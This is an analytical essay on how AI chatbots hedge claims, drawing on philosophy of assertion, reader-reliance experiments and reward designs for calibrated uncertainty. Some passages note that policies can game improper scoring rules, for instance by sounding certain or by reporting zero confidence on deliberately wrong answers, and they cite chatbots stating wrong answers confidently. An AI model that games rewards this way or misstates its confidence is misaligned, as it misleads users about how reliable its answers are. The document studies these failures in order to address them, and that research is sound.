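Mandel's complaint and Fisher's reply are strong objections to the laboratory evidence, but they do not answer the case of Agamemnon, who knows that he is considering a single act. Fisher accepts that Bermúdez has other arguments that need separate answers. Ordinary medical choices can have the same structure. A user who takes ibuprofen for a bad back is relieving her pain and also risking her control of her blood pressure. She may know that these are the same act and still be swayed by each description. If Bermúdez is right, a chatbot that mentions only one of them can influence her decision without telling her anything false or new. Rewarding the two one-sided responses equally would not prevent this, because the policy would keep producing whichever description it already produced more often. A response that included both would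 give her a fuller basis for her decision, and a reward model could score it higher without breaking description invariance.

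## What a hedge changes for the speaker and the reader

People use the word "hedging" for at least three different things. Suppose the user on lisinopril asks whether ibuprofen will raise her blood pressure. A chatbot could soften a flat "Ibuprofen will raise your blood pressure" in any of these ways:

- Weaker commitment: "I think ibuprofen will raise your blood pressure."
- Different claim: "There's a 60 per cent chance that ibuprofen will raise your blood pressure", or "Ibuprofen will sort of raise your blood pressure."
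- General disclaimer: "This chatbot can make mistakes", in small print under every conversation.

Suppose she takes the ibuprofen and her blood pressure stays the same. The answer with "I think" was wrong about what she asked. The answer with "60 per cent" may still have been right, since it allowed a 40 per cent chance of this outcome. "Sort of" replaces the original claim with a vaguer one, and the disclaimer isn't about blood pressure. Only "I think" plainly keeps the content fixed while reducing the speaker's commitment to it. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) reserves the word "hedge" for expressions of this kind, not for words that only make the content vaguer.

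Like "may" in the prescribing information, "probably" can either hedge a claim or be part of the claim, depending on the question. If somebody asks who left the party and hears "Jane probably left", "probably" hedges the answer that Jane left, and someone could fairly object that only Jack left. If the question was who *probably* left, the same sentence is an unhedged claim about a probability, and the fair objection is that Jane was unlikely to have left. A developer therefore can't find hedges by searching responses for a list of words. A reward model also receives the prompt, so it could in principle tell the two uses apart.

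Replacing "possibly" or "I think" with a percentage can change what the speaker conveys. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. People also read the word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse, for instance when a doctor says that deafness rather than insomnia is possible. A number removes that ambiguity, but it can suggest more precision than the speaker has.

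### What a speaker holds back

Benton and van Elswyk argue that a hedge lowers a speaker's commitment from knowledge to something weaker. Their evidence is which sentences sound odd. "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure, I believe, but I don't know that it does" sounds fine. "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure, but I don't know that it does" sounds like a contradiction, although both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. Adding a claim to know makes the hedge look pointless, as in "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure, I believe; indeed, I know it does." The pattern makes sense if a plain statement already presents the speaker as knowing, and a hedge lets the speaker avoid this.

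They then propose that a hedge weakens commitment because a speaker takes on more responsibility when she presents herself as having a stronger epistemic position, meaning better grounds for her claim. Knowing something takes more than thinking it, so a speaker who says "I think" takes on less responsibility.

This explanation doesn't fit every theory of assertion. Some philosophers hold that to assert something is to take on a duty to defend it, whatever the speaker believes. On their view, presenting oneself as knowing is a common side effect of asserting, not an essential part of it. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that such theories can explain hedging, because a hedge changes how the speaker presents her grounds, which on these theories should leave the duty untouched.

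The linguist Manfred Krifka's model avoids this difficulty. In his account, someone who says "The buffet is probably open" commits herself fully to the smaller claim that she considers it probable that the buffet is open. That claim is easier to defend, and it doesn't commit her to the buffet being open. If Krifka is right, words like "probably" do change what the speaker commits to, and the flat and hedged answers share less content than they seem to.

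The disagreement matters when someone has to grade a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." If "I think" only weakens the force of the assertion, the answer is mistaken about Australia. If the chatbot has claimed only to think so, a grader might mark the answer true, and every hedged falsehood would pass. Whichever theory is correct, a grader who wants to know how often hedged answers are right must check the hedged claim itself.

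Benton and van Elswyk's last question is whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion. Anyone who holds that speakers should assert only what they know has a strong reason to say no. If it were, a person who says "Jane left, I guess" would break the rule, although she has done nothing wrong and has said openly that she is guessing. On this view, she has performed a different act, such as guessing or conjecturing. The drawback is that there may have to be as many kinds of act as there are degrees of confidence.

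Rachel McKinnon's theory counts all hedged claims as assertions and requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons suited to the context. Benton and van Elswyk object that this makes hedging mysterious, because a speaker who already meets the standard has no reason to hedge. Sanford Goldberg thinks the required standard varies with context. He suggested to them that a hedged claim that falls short of it might be an "assertion by courtesy", which listeners accept because the speaker is trying to help. Benton and van Elswyk reply that a speaker who admits to breaking a rule is still breaking it.

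The standard that comes with a label matters more to a rater than the label itself. If a hedged answer is a guess, the rater should ask whether the evidence was good enough for a guess. Marking it down merely because the chatbot didn't know the answer applies the standard for a flat assertion.

### The default signal of knowledge

Peter van Elswyk has developed the knowledge account further in two papers. The first, *Hedging in discourse*, argues that a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows its content. A hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. A listener can naturally ask "How do you know?" after "The monstera wilted", but the question is out of place after "The monstera wilted, I think", because the speaker has not presented herself as knowing.

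The weaker position can belong to someone other than the speaker. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" also answers the question with less than full confidence, but it doesn't show how sure the speaker is. Chatbots often write sentences like this, such as "Some doctors believe that ibuprofen is best avoided." A reader will probably take that as weaker than a flat claim, but she learns what some doctors think rather than how reliable the chatbot is on the subject.

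The other paper, van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, is about what the listener gains. Van Elswyk argues that a speaker who couldn't hedge would face a dilemma whenever she had useful information that she didn't know to be true. She could keep quiet, and the listener wouldn't get the information, or she could state it plainly and mislead the listener about her grounds. Hedging lets her share it while warning the listener that believing it is risky. A model trained never to hedge would likewise have to choose between refusing to answer and presenting a guess as knowledge.

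He proposes that speakers should use a sentence, whether plain or hedged, only if they are in the position it signals. "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure" requires knowing that it does, "I think" requires thinking so, and "probably" requires that the speaker's evidence make it probable. On the speaker's word alone, a listener is justified in being at most as confident as the speaker signalled, and she can pass challenges back to the speaker only up to that level. If a chatbot tells a user "It's possible that ibuprofen raises blood pressure" and she tells her brother flatly that it does, she has to defend the added confidence herself.

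The rule forbids a speaker to sound surer than she is but lets her sound less sure. Somebody who knows a fact also thinks it, so "I think" is not a lie. She may say it to be polite, or to escape blame if the conversation turns hostile. Van Elswyk argues that this leaves the listener worse off, with grounds for a weaker belief than the speaker could have supported. He adds that the speaker still misleads, because "I think" suggests that she doesn't know. Catching her is hard, since she can always claim that she really was unsure.

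### Whether a plain statement claims so much

How much a hedge weakens a statement depends on how much the statement would convey without it. The philosophers Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that a plain statement conveys far less than knowledge. In one example, Liam is 55 per cent confident that John will bring Indian food for dinner, with Chinese, Thai and Italian less likely. When asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would find that strange. In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. When asked who will win, a colleague says "It'll be Claire", although her chance is one in four.

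Mandelkern and Dorst also point out that people usually invite plain statements by asking "What do you think?" and rarely by asking "What are you certain of?" Someone who hears Liam's answer can report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian, but can't report from the answer alone that Liam is certain of it. They conclude that a speaker only needs to believe what she says, and that belief itself can be weak.

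A defender of the knowledge view can reply that Liam is predicting or guessing, which are different acts with lower standards. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to these finer categories. But they say that if philosophers define assertion as the act that requires knowledge, then the claim that assertion requires knowledge is true only by definition.

Moore's paradox is a harder problem for Mandelkern and Dorst. If belief is enough for assertion, "John will bring Indian, but I don't know that he will" should be acceptable. They respond with the example of a quiz-show contestant who has to guess when the Seven Years' War began. She can say that she doesn't know, and then say "The war started in 1760," but she can't combine the two in one sentence, even though she is allowed to guess. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds just as bad, and no sensible rule requires people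 to assert only what they would bet their lives on. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that a speaker must *act* as if she were certain for the length of a single speech act. They admit that they can't explain why such a rule would exist, so their proposal describes the pattern more than it explains it. Van Elswyk and Benton published a reply in 2023.

Both sides agree that a speaker who says "I think" signals that she doesn't know. They disagree about what a listener can assume when she leaves it out. Suppose a speaker knows some answers and has hunches about others, and her hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. If she follows van Elswyk's rule, her plain statements are always right, and a hedge should lower a listener's confidence from 100 per cent to 60. If she talks as Mandelkern and Dorst describe, and half of her plain statements are hunches, those statements are right 80 per cent of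 the time. A hedge should then lower confidence half as much, from 80 per cent to 60.

The theories differ less when a mistake would have serious consequences. Mandelkern and Dorst think that speakers balance accuracy against informativeness, and that the right balance depends on the setting. Suppose someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque asks whether the bank is open. If you aren't sure, "It's open" is a bad answer and "I think it's open" is a good one, because the plain version lets her assume that you know. A question about combining medicines is more like the bank case than the lottery case, so a hedge there takes away nearly as much on their theory as on van Elswyk's, whereas in a pub quiz it takes away little. A reward model that added or subtracted the same amount for "I think" in the medicine question and the pub quiz would be wrong in at least one of them.

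A speaker can also avoid both error and hedging by making a less informative claim, such as "Ibuprofen can interact with some medicines." But this doesn't answer the user's question about lisinopril. If raters punished mistakes and disliked hedges, a policy could score well by making claims like this one.

### How far a hedge protects the speaker

These theories predict that people hold a hedging speaker less responsible when a claim turns out false. In *Assertion Strength and Commitment Modification in Spanish*, the linguist Kocher (2026) tested this online with 101 native speakers of European Spanish and analysed the answers of 98. Participants read short stories in which somebody makes a claim. In one, a friend called Isabela says that an Italian restaurant is the best, or that it is *quizás* (maybe), *probablemente* (probably) or *realmente* (really) the best. Participants then learn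 that the restaurant has either almost nothing but five-star reviews or several recent cases of food poisoning. They used a slider to rate how strongly they felt Isabela should justify her claim.

When the claim turned out true, few people expected a justification, and the wording made no significant difference. When it turned out false, expectations of a justification were high for all four versions, but significantly lower for "maybe" than for the unmodified claim or the one with "really". Expectations for "probably" did not differ significantly from those for "maybe", and were significantly lower than for the unmodified claim only when Kocher pooled the true and false outcomes. "Really" and the unmodified claim did not differ significantly.

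The results support the general idea that hedges reduce accountability, but only "maybe" clearly did so in the cases that matter most, where the speaker was wrong. Even that finding is not very secure, because the extra effect of "maybe" on false claims was only borderline significant in a further analysis that allowed for differences between the stories. Kocher notes that a larger sample might show clearer differences between the wordings, and that the results don't decide between theories of public commitment and theories of belief, since people might equally demand an explanation from someone who expressed a strong belief and was wrong.

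Kocher started from the puzzle that "It surely will be sunny at the weekend" sounds weaker than "It will be sunny at the weekend," even though "surely" expresses strong certainty. Van Elswyk's account suggests that this is because a speaker who knew it would be sunny wouldn't need "surely". Kocher didn't test the Spanish equivalent, *seguramente*. If "surely" does weaken the statement, a classifier that counts every certainty word as a sign of extra confidence will misclassify some hedged answers as confident.

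### What readers do with it

Responsibility matters, but a user mostly needs to decide whether to act on an answer or check it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this decision with a game. Participants saw questions about capital cities that they were unlikely to know the answers to, along with replies from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The researchers based Marvin's phrases on those that language models had used most often earlier in the study.

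In the first version, 25 participants each saw 106 questions and only the opening words of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's", so they had only the wording to guide them. Nearly 90 per cent relied on Marvin when a reply expressed certainty, and nearly 90 per cent also did so when it began with a plain statement such as "The answer is". When a reply hedged, about 90 per cent chose to look the answer up.

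Van Elswyk's theory predicts this, because if a plain statement already signals knowledge, "I'm certain" adds little. But the experiment can't rule out the weaker view. Participants had only two options, so somebody who is 65 per cent confident in Marvin may make the same choice as somebody who is 95 per cent confident. A slider like Kocher's might have revealed a difference.

The other three versions tested what happens when people learn from experience. Each had 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds. They now saw Marvin's whole answer and found out the result after each decision. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish on zero. To remove careless players, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20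 per cent.

- In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded certain when he was right and hedged when he was wrong.
- In the overconfident version, he sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and was calibrated for the remaining 30.
- In the underconfident version, he hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds, and was calibrated afterwards.

Scores were lower while Marvin's wording was misleading. After early overconfidence, they stayed lower in the later rounds, although his wording had become a perfect guide again. The size of the original error can't explain this, because overconfidence and underconfidence would reduce a player's score equally if she simply followed the wording. With half of the 50 answers right, she would score 25 in the calibrated version and 20 in either of the others. She would lose five points on five bad bets in the overconfident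 version and miss five good bets in the underconfident one. Five confident mistakes out of 50 answers were apparently enough to stop people from making full use of Marvin's wording once it was reliable again.

Ulmer and colleagues review research on human speakers showing that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong, while speakers who hedge keep more of people's trust.

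Zhou and colleagues collected their phrases between June and November 2023 from GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models that are now several generations old. Better models alone don't make the findings about readers out of date, because the participants were reacting to words. But people have had three more years of practice with chatbots and may now read the same words differently. The groups were also small, and the game didn't penalize checking. A user who has to ring a pharmacist to check an answer will probably check fewer hedged answers than these players did.

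Players trusted the wording of the 2023 models much more than it deserved. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, Zhou and colleagues found that answers with expressions of certainty were right 53 per cent of the time and hedged ones 32 per cent. The hedges carried information, but this 21-point gap was much smaller than the gap in people's reliance. At 53 per cent accuracy, a player who relied on every confident answer would earn only 0.06 points per question. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to human raters, who disfavoured text that expressed uncertainty.

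By 2025 the results were mixed. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that the link between wording and accuracy ranged from perfect to reversed, where wrong answers got the more confident wording. They also cite a *Columbia Journalism Review* test from March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, hedged only 7.5 per cent of its responses and never declined to answer. Readers who react to hedges as strongly as Zhou's participants did will benefit from some models' wording and be harmed by others'.

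### When every answer carries a hedge

A hedge makes people check, but these results don't necessarily favour hedging whenever there is any doubt. If a chatbot begins every answer with "I'm not sure, but", the hedge gives readers no information about which answers to check, just as hedges added at random don't. At most, like a small-print disclaimer, it warns newcomers that the chatbot can be wrong.

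A hedge that carries no information can still affect people. Imagine a chatbot that hedges all of its 100 answers and gets 10 wrong. A new user who takes the hedges seriously checks all 100 answers to catch the 10 mistakes. A regular user has learned to ignore the hedges, so she checks nothing and accepts all 10 mistakes. If the chatbot instead hedged only its 20 least certain answers, and these included 8 of the mistakes, either user could catch those 8 with 20 checks.

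Regular listeners can partly correct for a speaker's habits. Van Elswyk describes a listener who knows that a friend says "probably" even about things the friend knows, so the listener can reasonably be surer than the word alone would justify. A chatbot's regular user could learn to do the same, but this would only match her confidence to the chatbot's average accuracy. The chatbot would then have no easy way to warn her about a particular answer, because she would have learned to discount its usual warning.

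The objection therefore counts against hedging every answer, not against hedging itself, and it counts equally against never hedging. It also doesn't require every chatbot to make flat statements by default. A chatbot that wrote "I think" before most answers, "I'm sure" before its safest and "this is a guess" before its weakest would still help readers judge how much to trust each answer, if they had time to learn what it meant by each phrase.

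## How rewards score hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues tested how a reward model scores hedges. They gave an open model trained by the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, with responses built on 30 phrases that language models often used. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Expressions of certainty scored well below plain statements, so the reward model wasn't simply favouring confidence.

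The researchers also examined the comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 per cent against 2.72 per cent. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones.

These differences are small, and they don't prove that raters disliked the hedge itself. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so a rater who cared only about the facts would also reject more of them. The reward scores suggest a much stronger dislike. Given the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged responses, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the plain version more than 99 per cent of the time. Raters' choices show no preference that strong, although the two results aren't strictly comparable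 because the texts in the data differed in many ways besides the hedge.

Training data can also shift a reward model toward hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained one on pairs in which the chosen response usually had more hedging words. On a separate set of pairs, the correlation between the model's preference and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen responses were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so the hedges may not account for the whole change.

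### The penalty in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and a Skywork model that led a standard leaderboard. They used four sets of questions with known answers, covering school mathematics, academic subjects and general reasoning. Each answer came in a flat version ("The answer is Canberra") and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they required this order from any reward model that is capable of the task:

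r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging a correct answer should not raise its score, and hedging an incorrect answer should not lower it. Any correct answer, hedged or not, should score at least as well as any incorrect one.

The reward models often broke this order. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored the correct answer above a flat incorrect one. Hedging only the correct answer lowered this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the flat incorrect one 26.5 per cent of the time. It scored a hedged mistake above a flat one 0.7 per cent of the time. The other models usually scored flat mistakes higher too, although the Allen Institute's model scored hedged mistakes higher 63 per cent of the time on one set of questions.

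The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, but it was close to chance on school mathematics even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. It scored an unhedged correct answer above a hedged one in 49 to 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the questions. This preference is much weaker than the near-certain one implied by the scores from 2024. The penalty for hedging seems to depend heavily on the question and the exact phrase, so a single figure for one reward model may not apply to other uses.

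### Removing a direction for hedging

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the bias without retraining the models. A reward model converts a question and response into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the score from it. The researchers averaged the activations of many hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers stated flatly. They scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction **p** that roughly represents hedging. For any new response with activation **h**, they replaced **h** with

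**h**_null = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

The product **p** · **h** measures how far the response lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If an activation had only two numbers and the first measured hedging, α = 1 would move a response at (3, 5) to (0, 5). With α = 0.5 it would move to (1.5, 5), and with α = 1.5 it would overshoot to (−1.5, 5).

The correction nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy.

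| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 per cent after the correction. In the 257 cases on that test where the correction changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain than the one it replaced, at 3.29 against 2.40 on average on a ten-point scale.

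The correction replaced a strong bias against hedges with something closer to indifference, but the models still didn't follow the required order. Even on questions where a model ranked the flat answers correctly, it now preferred the hedged version of the correct answer to the flat one 24 to 45 per cent of the time. With incorrect answers, the hedged version should always have scored at least as high as the flat one, but it won only 44 to 83 per cent of comparisons.

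Fein and colleagues report a more encouraging pattern after the correction. The reward models mostly preferred unhedged answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, as if their preferences now depended on their uncertainty. This is useful only if the policy is uncertain about the same questions. A policy that is more accurate in chemistry than its reward model would get extra reward for hedging chemistry answers it reliably gets right.

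A developer would also have to tune the strength of the correction, α, separately for each model, using questions with known answers. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with the model's accuracy on the question. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and vanished at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 1 cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while α = 0.5 left it almost unchanged. The researchers didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards, so they don't show whether such a policy would hedge in the right places.

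### When hedging pays

Even a reward model that always followed the required order might not teach a policy to hedge well. Suppose a policy has a probability *a* of being right about some question. A flat answer earns r(C) if it is right and r(I) if it is wrong, so its expected reward is a·r(C) + (1 − a)·r(I). The expected reward of the hedged answer is a·r(C+U) + (1 − a)·r(I+U). The policy gains by hedging only if

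a(r(C) − r(C+U)) < (1 − a)(r(I+U) − r(I))

The left side is the policy's expected loss from hedging a correct answer, and the right side is its expected gain from hedging a wrong one. The order of the rewards guarantees that neither side is negative, but it doesn't determine how large they are. All three sets of rewards below follow this order.

| r(C) | r(C+U) | r(I+U) | r(I) | Hedging pays when *a* is below |
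|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |

With the first set, a policy should state even a blind guess among four options without hedging, since the guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. With the last set, it should hedge even an answer that it is 85 per cent sure of.

To choose among such sets, a developer can ask what a reader would come to believe. Suppose a reader gives a flat answer a 0.9 chance of being right and a hedged one 0.6. We can measure her error by squaring the difference between her belief and the truth, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0:

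- Flat and correct: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01
- Hedged and correct: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16
- Hedged and incorrect: (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36
- Flat and incorrect: (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81

If the reward is minus the loss, these numbers satisfy Fein and colleagues' order. Hedging adds 0.15 to the loss when the answer is correct and subtracts 0.45 when it is incorrect. If a policy is right with probability *a*, hedging lowers its expected loss when 0.15*a* < 0.45(1 − *a*), that is, when *a* is below 0.75. For a policy that is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.25 without hedging and 0.22 with it. At 80 per cent, the expected loss is 0.17 without hedging and 0.20 with it.

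With squared errors, the better wording is the one that leaves the reader's belief closer to the policy's true chance of being right, so the threshold of 0.75 is halfway between her two possible beliefs. If she took the hedge to mean 0.3, the threshold would fall to 0.6. The right reward for a hedge therefore depends on how people read it.

### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Squared error suits this purpose because it gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an answer is right with probability *a* and the reader believes it with probability *q*, her expected loss is

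a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = (q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the loss is smallest when q = a. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The squared-error rule, known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and in the example above it would raise the threshold for hedging from 0.75 to about 0.77.

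Some natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is a loss equal to the unsquared distance between the forecast and the truth. If an answer is right 70 per cent of the time, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while claiming certainty has an expected loss of 0.30. A policy trained on this rule would learn to sound certain whenever it was more likely right than wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent reward designs that are not proper scoring rules, and so don't necessarily give a model an incentive to be calibrated.

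A proper rule can also help a policy choose among several hedges. The prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025) list phrases with numerical readings, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.51 for "about even". If readers interpret the phrases this way, then of these three, expected squared error is lowest for "almost certain" when the chance of being right is above about 0.80, for "probably" when it is between about 0.60 and 0.80, and for "about even" when it is below about 0.60.

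### Rewarding a response through its reader

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea. They call a language model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a doctor reads such a model's notes on many patients, the diagnoses she gives a 60 per cent chance should be right about 60 per cent of the time.

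This definition applies to a whole paragraph, which may contain a dozen claims with different degrees of confidence. It also leaves the decision to the reader, who can act on a 60 per cent chance if they would lose little by being wrong, or check first if more is at stake.

The training method first teaches a model to express some doubt. Band and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, write many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another language model then summarised them in one paragraph, with statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90 per cent of the paragraphs named the same group in answer to a music question, the summary would express high confidence in that answer. The researchers then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these summaries.

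Reinforcement learning came next. For each round, the method works like this:

1. It takes a trivia question with a known answer and uses the question to produce a broader request, such as to write a paragraph about the topic.
2. The policy writes the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader receives the paragraph and the original question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

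If the paragraph leads the reader to assign the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent, the reward is about −0.11. At 60 per cent it is −0.51, and at 10 per cent it is −2.30. A hedged mistake can therefore receive a smaller penalty than an unhedged one, particularly if the paragraph mentions the correct answer as another possibility.

Using a large language model as the reader in every round would take a lot of compute, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate one. The first extracts the possible answers from a paragraph, and the second gives each a probability. These probabilities don't automatically add up to one, so a paragraph that led to a probability of 90 per cent for each of three rival answers would score as well as one that did so for the correct answer alone. To prevent this, the method penalises totals above or below one. It also includes the usual penalty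 for moving too far from the policy's starting behaviour.

Band and colleagues measured the results with expected calibration error. This metric groups forecasts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If readers are 80 per cent confident in a group of answers and 70 per cent of the answers are correct, the group's gap is 10 percentage points.

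On trivia questions, the new model was at least as accurate as a version trained only to be correct, and its calibration error was much lower. This held for both human and simulated readers, although both were told to ignore what they already knew. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies of 500 people, which the model was not trained to write. The model's calibration error was comparable to that of methods using GPT-4, though GPT-4 was far more accurate.

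A low calibration error can be misleading, because a model can achieve one by expressing the same confidence in everything, as long as that confidence matches its average accuracy. Band and colleagues found that their model expressed a wide range of confidence levels and that its accuracy closely tracked them. However, the biographies may have become more accurate partly by becoming less detailed. Band and colleagues attribute the gain of the version trained only on summaries to its making more claims that were correct but less precise. Preference-trained reward models may encourage such claims, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that these models favoured vague statements more often than people did.

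### Other ways to reward uncertainty

Another approach is to repair the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) shows that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality, and proposes two remedies. One includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that it can learn when high confidence is appropriate. The other adjusts each reward during the policy's training according to how it compares with a running average of earlier rewards. Both reduced calibration error while performing similarly to ordinary training. Unlike Band and colleagues' method, neither requires simulating a reader's beliefs.

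Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", so a model improves its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough, and want the designers of the main existing tests to change the scoring. For example, if a mistake lost three points and "I don't know" still scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence. Partial credit for admitting ignorance doesn't solve the problem if it is too small. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the test WildBench gives some credit for this, but its guidelines still suggest a lower score than for a fair answer with minor fabrications.

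This kind of grading penalises silence, but hedging doesn't affect the score. "I think it's Canberra" and "It's Canberra" both get the point, and "I think it's Sydney" and "It's Sydney" both get nothing. The scores satisfy Fein and colleagues' order, because that order allows ties, but a policy never scores higher by hedging.

Damani and colleagues tackled this with a reward called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a numerical confidence *q*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula, with *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

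reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards accuracy and the second is a Brier penalty. A policy that is right with probability *a* does best by reporting a confidence of q = a, which gives an expected reward of a². The policy therefore earns more both by being more accurate and by reporting its confidence honestly.

Even among proper scoring rules, the choice matters. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, a policy with a 50 per cent chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, if it reported its confidence honestly. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would score exactly 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Band and colleagues can use the logarithmic score safely because their reward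 depends on how much probability the reader gives to the correct answer, and reporting zero confidence in a wrong answer doesn't by itself raise that probability.

Later designs modify RLCR or compete with it. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and considers the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a rival that trains the words stating confidence separately from the reasoning, because accuracy and calibration can conflict. *LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to confidence scores in long answers and can penalise a confident mistake more than an uncertain one.

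A proper scoring rule determines which forecast would earn the most reward, but training may not find that forecast, so the rule doesn't guarantee the best calibration in practice. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier-based reward reduced calibration error on factual questions from the original model's 42 per cent to 15.7 per cent. A reward that used confidence targets derived from the model's own uncertainty reduced it to 7.2 per cent. The Brier version was slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, scoring 83.4 against 81.5.

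Most of these methods calibrate a numerical confidence score, but users mostly read sentences. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, points out that a model can have perfectly calibrated scores and still state every answer without hedging, so users can't see which answers are uncertain. One remedy is to translate the score into words. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) does this by choosing hedges to match a target confidence, using human ratings of how confident each phrase sounds. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead trains a model to leave unreliable material out of its final answer. This avoids misplaced hedges but withholds uncertain information that the user might have wanted.

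### Answers, readers and habits

Band and colleagues' method and RLCR both require the correct answer, which is easy to get for trivia but much harder for many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether a particular patient should worry about taking two medicines together. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) may avoid this problem by replacing the answer key with another model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The method still uses 1,024 labelled examples to calibrate this second model, the judge, which then stays fixed while the policy trains. Its main training experiment uses mathematics problems, which already have answer keys. If the judge is overconfident about an unfamiliar subject, the policy will probably learn to be overconfident about it too.

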